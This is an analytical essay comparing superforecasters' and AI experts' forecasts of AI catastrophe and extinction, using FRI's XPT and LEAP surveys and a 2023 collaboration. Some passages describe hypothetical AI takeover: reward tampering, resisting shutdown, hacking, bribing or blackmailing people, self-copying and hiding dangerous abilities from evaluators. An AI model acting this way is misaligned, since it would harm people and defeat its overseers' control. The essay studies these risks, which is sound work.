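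Since the XPT, superforecasters seem to have changed their minds more about when AGI will arrive than about whether it will arrive this century. On the XPT's Bostrom question, they gave AGI a 21% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2100. LEAP's superforecasters gave it slightly more than 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Some of the difference may not reflect changed minds, because the definitions of AGI differ and the forecasters may not be the same people.

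LEAP provides better evidence from people who answered the same question twice. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, it asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The difference between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level.

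This scale measures AI's importance, not its danger, and people can come to expect more powerful AI without becoming more afraid of it. In the same survey, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

If both groups had kept their conditional risks from the post-tournament survey, the new dates would have widened the gap in extinction risk. With a 60% chance of AGI by 2070, roughly what the LEAP experts' dates imply, the superforecasters' risk would be 0.64% and the experts' 4%. That gap of 3.4 points would be nearly twice the original 1.8 points.

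### Forecasting what other people will think

LEAP asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, rather than the probability of AGI itself. This lets FRI settle the question without ruling on every detail of the definition, but it makes the answer partly a forecast of opinion. A superforecaster with unusually strict standards for AGI could think it far away and still expect most of the panel to agree in the 2040s that it had arrived. The wording may therefore make the groups look closer than they are. It also leaves out any AGI that kills people before they can agree that it exists.

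FRI had already had a problem with a similar question. In the first LEAP survey, in 2025, it described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description as the best match for reality. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, including an expert figure of 23% for rapid progress.

The share of votes a forecaster predicts for an option can differ widely from the probability they give it of being the majority's choice. A forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of the panel to be impressed enough to choose "rapid", should answer 20%, even though they give "rapid" no chance of winning a majority. Someone who is certain that most panellists will choose "rapid" might answer 70%, because they don't expect the panel to be unanimous. So an average answer of 23% is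 compatible with a very wide range of probabilities.

According to a reader's comment on *Introducing LEAP*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the blogger titotal published a detailed explanation of the error after discussing it with FRI. FRI revised its report and the announcement to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel. FRI had also reported the scenarios as if they would happen as described, but panellists were only predicting which would be the closest match. "Slow progress" would be the closest match even if AI barely improved.

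The 2026 question avoids titotal's main objection. It has a yes-or-no answer, so 80% is a real probability. But it is the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which could happen years before or after the technology itself arrives.

### Experts' forecasts of AI catastrophe

From May 19 to June 10, 2026, LEAP asked about global catastrophes, using nearly the same definition as the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the experts' medians for catastrophes caused by AI if progress by 2030 is slow or rapid. Their medians without either assumption appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The table adds the XPT's medians for comparison:

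| Probability of AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

FRI also asked LEAP's superforecasters about AI catastrophe, but neither article gives their medians. If FRI has published them, they would be in the full report on the LEAP website. Without them, we can't tell whether the gap in estimates of catastrophe has closed.

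The experts thought the danger depended heavily on the speed of AI progress. Their median risk estimate for 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, and their median for 2030 was about twelve times as high. Many respondents, optimists and pessimists alike, wrote that fast progress would give governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

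The median expert also attributed a larger share of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI when assuming rapid progress (about two-thirds) than when assuming slow progress (about 30%).

FRI does give both groups' forecasts for a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the chance at 70% and the median expert at 62%. Both gave a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. So superforecasters no longer expect less harm from AI than experts do, at least for disasters of this size.

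That doesn't show they agree about catastrophe. Killing a tenth of humanity means more than 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the threshold for the smaller event. A faulty program in a power grid could kill 50 people without anyone losing control of AI. Superforecasters could easily expect such accidents without expecting an AI catastrophe.

FRI also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median probability of 12.3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, more than twice the LEAP experts' 5%. One AI model had matched superforecasters' accuracy on FRI's forecasting benchmark that July. So a forecaster can match superforecasters' accuracy on short-range questions without sharing the low risk estimates that superforecasters gave in the XPT. But AI models learn from text that includes people's published estimates of AI risk, so their forecasts aren't an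 independent check.

### Different experts gave lower estimates

The median expert's estimate of AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12% in the XPT and 5% in LEAP. The lower figure doesn't show that experts had become less worried, because LEAP's panel probably had a smaller share of people who took up the subject out of fear of AI. FRI had found the XPT's experts partly by advertising for people who had studied existential risk. Murphy and colleagues describe LEAP's panel as 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, including leading AI scientists.

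Even assuming rapid progress, LEAP's experts put the risk at 10%, below the 12% that the XPT's experts gave with no such assumption. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, so doubts about its arrival can't explain the lower figure. LEAP's experts must have thought such AI would be less dangerous than the XPT's experts did, or have been much less inclined to give high probabilities in general.

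The gap could look much smaller even if nobody changed their mind, because LEAP and the XPT asked different experts. If LEAP's superforecasters gave the same 2.13% as the XPT's, the gap would be 2.87 points, about 70% smaller than the XPT's 9.87. A fair test would compare the same people over time, or at least track the gap between LEAP's experts and its superforecasters across successive surveys.

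### How much could arrival still explain?

If arrival means AGI before 2100, the two groups gave it the same 80% probability, so disagreement about arrival explains no part of any remaining gap. This holds whatever the gap's size, so we don't need the superforecasters' catastrophe medians to conclude it.

The groups might still disagree about how soon AI will become very capable. For that, the economic study that closed in February 2026 provides probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios. AI experts' medians were 30%, 50% and 15%, and superforecasters' were 40.5%, 46% and 10%. Scaling each set to add up to 100% makes it possible to work out the risk that LEAP's experts implicitly gave to the moderate scenario:

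5% = 31.6% × 2% + 52.6% × moderate risk + 15.8% × 10%

The moderate risk comes to 5.3%, which is plausible because it lies between the 2% for slow progress and the 10% for rapid progress. If the experts kept these risks but adopted the superforecasters' scenario probabilities, their overall estimate would be:

42.0% × 2% + 47.7% × 5.3% + 10.4% × 10% = 4.4%

Disagreement about progress by 2030 therefore changes the experts' estimate by only 0.6 points. Moving five percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress in both groups' forecasts leaves this figure at about 0.6.

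The share of the gap that this represents depends on the superforecasters' missing median. The next table tries four invented values and assumes that, in every scenario, the superforecasters see the same fraction of the danger that the experts do:

| Superforecasters' assumed median for AI catastrophe by 2100 | Gap in points | Share due to AI progress (symmetric) | Share due to AI progress (log-ratio) |
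|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 9% | 8% |
| 2% | 3 | 14% | 14% |
| 3% | 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 4% | 1 | 57% | 57% |

If the superforecasters' median is still about 2%, as in the XPT, AI progress accounts for about a seventh of the gap. It accounts for more than half only if the gap is now small, at about one percentage point.

These shares may be slightly too high. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* found that in LEAP's next survey, in June and July 2026, superforecasters expected rapid progress to prevent fewer additional deaths from tuberculosis, HIV and malaria, relative to slow progress, than experts did. If superforecasters also think that faster progress makes less difference to the risk of catastrophe, their disagreement with experts about progress explains less of the gap. However, in METR's (2025) pilot,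 both groups' estimates of extreme events rose by similar factors when they assumed faster progress, which is a reason for caution.

The calculation combines two surveys with different experts, and the scenarios describe AI only in 2030. In the economic study, describing only 2030 could have hidden a lot of disagreement about later arrival. It could hide much less here, because the two groups' median years for AGI are only three years apart, and the superforecasters' median is the earlier one.

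### Events have overtaken some of these forecasts

LEAP's experts and superforecasters answered the AGI question in spring 2026, and AI has since progressed faster than most of the panel expected. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and a LEAP panellist, checked several of LEAP's forecasts that October in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less.

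Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and was more optimistic than most panellists. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. On METR's software tasks, both groups expected AI to reach about three and a half hours by the end of the year, but METR published a result of three hours and six minutes on May 8, before the survey closed.

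Experts have made similar mistakes. In LEAP's fourth survey, experts forecast the score that AI would reach on a coding benchmark in 2030. AI reached that score soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

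Both groups have probably moved their AGI dates earlier again, but their probability that it arrives this century can't rise much further. An increase from 80% to 100% would multiply the risk by at most 1.25, if the danger from AGI stayed the same. For LEAP's experts, that would raise the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 from 5% to at most 6.25%.

Learning that AI will surpass people by 2030 would matter much more, since LEAP's experts put the risk at 10% in that case. It could also widen the gap again in percentage points. If the superforecasters' median is 2% and their estimate is the same fraction of the experts' estimate in every scenario, it would rise to about 4.5%, and the gap would grow from 3 points to 5.5.

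## Why do the groups differ even when advanced AI is assumed?

By 2026, superforecasters and AI experts agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century, so any large gap left in their estimates of the danger must come mainly from what they expect to happen afterwards. The reasons that participants gave in the XPT and the 2023 collaboration mostly concern whether AI systems would acquire harmful goals, whether people would give them power, whether society would react in time, and whether it is feasible to kill nearly everyone. (Ratios, shares and illustrative figures in this section are own calculations from published figures.)

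Moderate differences on each of these steps are enough to produce a large gap. Giving each step a 32% chance of going badly, assuming the earlier ones have, puts the risk of extinction at about 1%, while giving each step 50% puts it at about 6%. Those totals are the two groups' medians for extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. FRI didn't ask for probabilities of the separate steps, so the evidence on which ones matter most comes from the written reasons and a few related forecasts.

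### Would AI systems acquire harmful goals?

The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration argued that an AI system could have a vast range of goals, and that few of those goals would require killing everyone. One skeptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call Gus (all participants' names are pseudonyms), put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and thought other skeptics would find that high. Others pointed out that violence and deception have drawbacks and risks for whoever uses them, or expected systems trained on human data to pick up human values.

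The concerned camp replied that an AI's goal can be dangerous even if it has nothing to do with people. Under instrumental convergence, very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In the XPT rationales that Hadshar quotes, one team imagined an AI that is trained to maximize a reward and finds it easiest to tamper with the reward itself. People who noticed would want to shut it down, so it would have a reason to stop them first. Another team imagined an AI that prevents metal from corroding by removing oxygen from the atmosphere.

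Instrumental convergence is a good answer to the argument that harmful goals are rare, because it implies that many harmless-sounding goals lead to conflict with people. It doesn't show how strongly a real system would pursue the intermediate aims that cause this conflict. The skeptics mostly accepted that instrumental convergence could happen, but said in 2023 that nobody had demonstrated it.

AI experts also disagree among themselves about whether advanced AI will have goals of its own. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. About 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, while 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems.

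Tests of AI models could provide evidence about the risk. The median skeptic put the chance that evaluators would find by 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. Most people in both camps said this finding would make them more worried. Kim, a skeptic, would raise their estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.02% to 5%. But Ume, in the concerned camp, would lower theirs from 60% to 3%, because they thought a dangerous system would be unlikely to reveal such abilities in a test, so one that did was probably safe.

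The groups' forecasts of different kinds of extinction suggest that this step matters a lot. Their medians differed by a factor of about 18 for extinction caused by people deliberately using AI, and by a factor of 800 for extinction caused intentionally by AI itself. Killing everyone is about as hard in both cases, and society has similar reasons to resist, but when people misuse AI, they supply the harmful goal. The much larger ratio for AI acting on its own therefore probably reflects disagreement about its goals, or about whether it would have the power to act on them.

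### Would people give AI power?

XPT forecasters with low estimates expected people to keep AI away from anything that could kill millions. One team argued that nobody has a reason to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because nuclear warfare involves delays that make faster decisions useless. Another team disagreed, because armed forces want to respond more quickly to a suspected attack and may come to believe that AI would make fewer mistakes.

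The concerned camp's best argument was about incentives. A company may think its AI has a small chance of causing a catastrophe and a much larger chance of making the company rich. If it goes ahead, it keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk. Competitors face the same choice, so one company's caution achieves little unless the companies coordinate. One skeptic partly accepted this kind of reasoning and raised their forecast from 0.10% to 0.12%, in part because AI might become so useful that people couldn't manage without it.

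AI might also gain power that nobody meant to give it. Some concerned participants thought it could hack into computer systems, or bribe and blackmail people into acting for it. Several skeptics thought it would need capable robots first.

This is probably the easiest of the four steps to observe before a catastrophe. Researchers can record which power grids, weapons and bank accounts AI systems operate, and whether a person has to approve what they do. But if people hand over more control, one side may see growing danger while the other sees evidence that the systems have proved reliable.

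### Would society react in time?

A skeptic called James compared people to an immune system. He argued that people would respond if an AI did something harmful, so an early accident would not by itself make extinction more likely. He also described a "warning paradox", in which predictions of disaster make disaster less likely because people act on them. An XPT team similarly argued that people tend to underestimate defences against new threats with no track record.

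The concerned camp answered that regulation usually comes years after the first problems, and that efforts against nuclear proliferation and climate change have fallen short. An XPT team added that safety research was lagging behind AI's abilities. The team cited a 2022 forecasting tournament in which forecasters underestimated AI's progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety.

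The immune system comparison works if the first harmful systems are weak enough for people to survive and learn from them. It fails if AI goes from harmless to uncontrollable within months, perhaps by improving itself. So even among people who agree on the date of AGI, part of the disagreement about society's response comes from different views on how suddenly very powerful AI would arrive.

The review of Carlsmith's report suggests that people's response to harmful AI is a major source of disagreement, because the superforecasters differed from Carlsmith most on whether people would permanently lose control after AI had already done great damage.

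Forecasters disagreed about what a smaller AI disaster would mean. FRI asked how they would react if, by 2030, AIs had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. Eight of the 11 skeptics said they would become more worried. In the concerned camp, six of eight people said the same when they answered quickly. When FRI asked for about an hour's thought, only three of seven did, and the other four said they would become less worried. One concerned participant would put the risk of existential catastrophe at 90% after such events, and another at 6%. Presumably some were thinking of how dangerous such AI must be, and others of how strongly governments would respond.

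### Is it feasible to kill nearly everyone?

The XPT's threshold for extinction was 5,000 survivors. One team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand belong to isolated peoples who don't depend on the rest of civilization. An AI that wanted resources or safety from attack would gain little by hunting them down. Skeptics in 2023 made the same argument about Iqaluit, a Canadian town reachable only by air or sea, and about more than seven million people in rural Papua New Guinea.

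Concerned participants thought these examples assumed too much about how the killing would happen. A superintelligent AI could first spend years changing the world so that few people lived in remote places, or it could invent weapons that nobody has thought of. It could also make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, and then it wouldn't need to find anyone. This reply is weak because it relies on abilities nobody can examine yet, but people's failure to think of a method is poor evidence that none exists.

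Forecasts of catastrophe and extinction give a rough test of how much this step matters. In the XPT, the AI experts' median for AI extinction by 2100 was 7.9 times the superforecasters', but their median for AI catastrophe was already 5.6 times as high. The chance that a catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone was 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, so the log-ratio method gives this last step's share of the gap as:

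ln (25% ÷ 17.8%) ÷ ln 7.9 = 0.34 ÷ 2.07 = 16%

The other 84% is disagreement about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all. The symmetric method gives the last step 19%.

This treats extinction as a kind of catastrophe, which is only approximately right. The deaths in a catastrophe must occur within a five-year period, but an AI could wipe people out more slowly. One skeptic wondered why an immortal AI would hurry when it could gradually sterilize the population. The 16% also covers only the step from killing a tenth of humanity to killing nearly everyone. Some XPT forecasters thought killing even a tenth would be extremely difficult, and that doubt is part of the 84%.

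The 2023 collaboration gives a very different result. It asked about AI reducing the population by more than half without causing extinction, and about three ways AI could cause extinction. Adding up the medians gives a rough comparison:

| Group | Mass death from AI by 2100, including extinction | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction as a share of mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
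| XPT AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| 2023 skeptics | 1.06% | 0.06% | 6% |
| 2023 concerned camp | 20.5% | 15.5% | 76% |

In the 2023 figures, the last step accounts for about 47% of the gap in extinction risk by the log-ratio method. The concerned camp thought that an AI able and willing to kill half of humanity would probably kill the rest. One of them, Riley, argued that such a system would be unlikely to care about the survivors, and might kill them by taking their resources or eliminate them as a possible threat. So the last step depends on the AI's goals as well as what is feasible.

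The 16% is the better guide to the dispute between typical superforecasters and AI experts. FRI sought concerned participants with high estimates of existential catastrophe, so people who feared that AI would kill many but not all were less likely to qualify. With fewer of them in the sample, extinction looks like a larger share of the mass death that concerned people fear.

In the XPT, the step from catastrophe to extinction accounts for a larger share of the gap when the deadline is earlier. For 2050, it accounts for 47%. The superforecasters' median for extinction by then was 4% of their median for catastrophe, compared with 22% for the experts. The superforecasters may have thought that finding the last survivors would take decades, which would fit their low estimates of how much of AGI's danger comes before 2100.

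Superforecasters thought a catastrophe caused by AI was more likely to kill nearly everyone than one caused by an engineered pathogen. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives their median forecasts from the survey taken after the tournament. They gave an engineered pathogen a 0.85% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, or about one extinction for every 85 catastrophes. For AI, the ratio was more than one in six. They seem to have accepted that an AI, unlike a virus, could pursue survivors, even though they doubted that this would happen.

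Advances in weapons would be the most direct evidence on feasibility. Five of the seven skeptics who said how they would react to progress in lethal technologies by 2030 would become more worried, compared with three of eight concerned participants. The concerned participants probably already assumed that a very capable AI would find a way.

### How far to trust a long argument

The camps could agree on many individual points and still reach very different risk estimates, because they disagreed about how to combine those points. According to Teshi, a concerned participant, skeptics multiply the probabilities of the things that have to go wrong for people to die out, which gives a low risk. Concerned participants start from the things that have to go right for people to survive, and multiplying those probabilities gives a low chance of survival and therefore a high risk.

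Suppose each list has three items, each with a 50% chance of happening. The skeptic's method gives a 12.5% chance of extinction, while the concerned participant's method gives a 12.5% chance of survival and therefore an 87.5% chance of extinction. The arithmetic is the same, but the answers differ because each side assumes a different outcome if any item on its list doesn't happen.

Skeptics thought human survival was the default because the world usually changes slowly. People have been around for hundreds of thousands of years, new technologies take a long time to spread, and many predictions of upheaval have failed. One skeptic mentioned the Y2K computer bug, and some XPT teams mentioned earlier failed predictions about AI. Skeptics also distrusted any forecast that depended on many theoretical steps, since one mistake could ruin the whole argument.

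The concerned camp thought the slow pace of past change, which the other camp relied on, was a poor guide to a world with something more intelligent than people in it. They preferred to compare AI with the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of many large mammals. One of them lowered their risk estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after seeing evidence that early humans had been less deadly to other human species than they had believed.

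In one call, Blake, a skeptic, and Wesley, a concerned participant, came close to identifying what divided them. Blake said that current safeguards didn't seem sufficient and that better ones might not come in time, but put the risk at around one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how those views were consistent. The moderator suggested that Blake was reserving most of the probability for developments nobody had thought of. Wesley then asked why nearly all of those should turn out well for people.

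That is a fair question, because unforeseen events can cause disasters as well as prevent them. But Wesley's comparison, that a random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would leave no humans, overstates the danger, because the future isn't a random arrangement and billions of people will be trying to stay alive in it.

A general distrust of long arguments would lower a forecaster's estimates for all four steps at once. In the example at the start of this section, lowering each estimate from 50% to 32% would be enough to produce the whole sixfold gap. This makes it hard to tell whether a forecaster has specific reasons for optimism about, say, regulation, or doubts the entire argument. AI's faster-than-expected progress is evidence against assuming that technology changes slowly, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a theory of what AI would do to people is reliable.

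### Do pessimists become experts?

The groups may also differ because of who joins them. People who already think the world is fragile may be more likely to study threats to it, in which case experts' high estimates would partly reflect the outlook that brought them to the field. Their agreement with one another would then be weaker evidence for those estimates, though this wouldn't prove them wrong.

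XPT participants' estimates for different dangers are correlated, which gives this some support. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters' estimates overall. Superforecasters and domain experts also differ on risks other than AI. For extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100, domain experts gave a median of 1%, 100 times the superforecasters' 0.01%. Disagreement about AGI is unlikely to be the main reason for that difference.

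The experts weren't unusually pessimistic about natural dangers such as asteroids, though, where forecasters don't have to predict how people will behave. Karger suggested to Rodriguez and Harris that the correlation might come from beliefs about how fragile the world is, or about how well regulators usually respond. Someone could form these factual beliefs by studying one danger closely, then apply them to others. The correlation alone doesn't show whether the experts were already pessimistic before they studied a danger or became pessimistic afterward.

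The superforecasters may also have been selected for a habit of expecting things to stay much as they are, because they built their records over short periods, when large changes are rare. That habit would be a disadvantage if AI is an exception.

### Do superforecasters know too little?

Superforecasters may have given low estimates because they didn't understand the technology. Karger accepted that this was possible, and also that the experts might have been biased. A reader commenting on Hadshar's summary argued that expertise should matter more for AI than for geopolitics. Most people know something about wars and elections from the news, and there are many similar cases in history, but few people can judge how an AI system that doesn't exist yet would behave.

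Another reader replied that extinction by AI would involve a struggle between AI and humanity, and that machine learning researchers have no special knowledge of who would win. Each reader is right about a different part of the question. Technical knowledge should help most in predicting an AI's goals, but predicting society's response takes knowledge of politics, and judging whether anything could kill nearly everyone takes knowledge of weapons and biology. Few people in either group could have been experts in all of these fields.

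The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their minds as they studied the subject, which suggests that ignorance isn't the main cause of the disagreement. But FRI had chosen them for their low estimates, so they may have been harder to persuade than most superforecasters.

Field's survey found that AI experts who knew more about AI safety were more worried. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% knew at most its name. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

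But the relationship is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which explains only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, who knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

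Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, so that people didn't choose what to read. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Views hardly changed, whichever passage people read. This counts against the idea that skeptics simply haven't heard the arguments, but a few minutes of reading is a weak test of what years of study would do.

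The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning concepts. A skeptic could therefore argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works, just as Field argues that people dismiss the danger because they don't know the safety research. Neither correlation shows which group is better at predicting what advanced AI would do.
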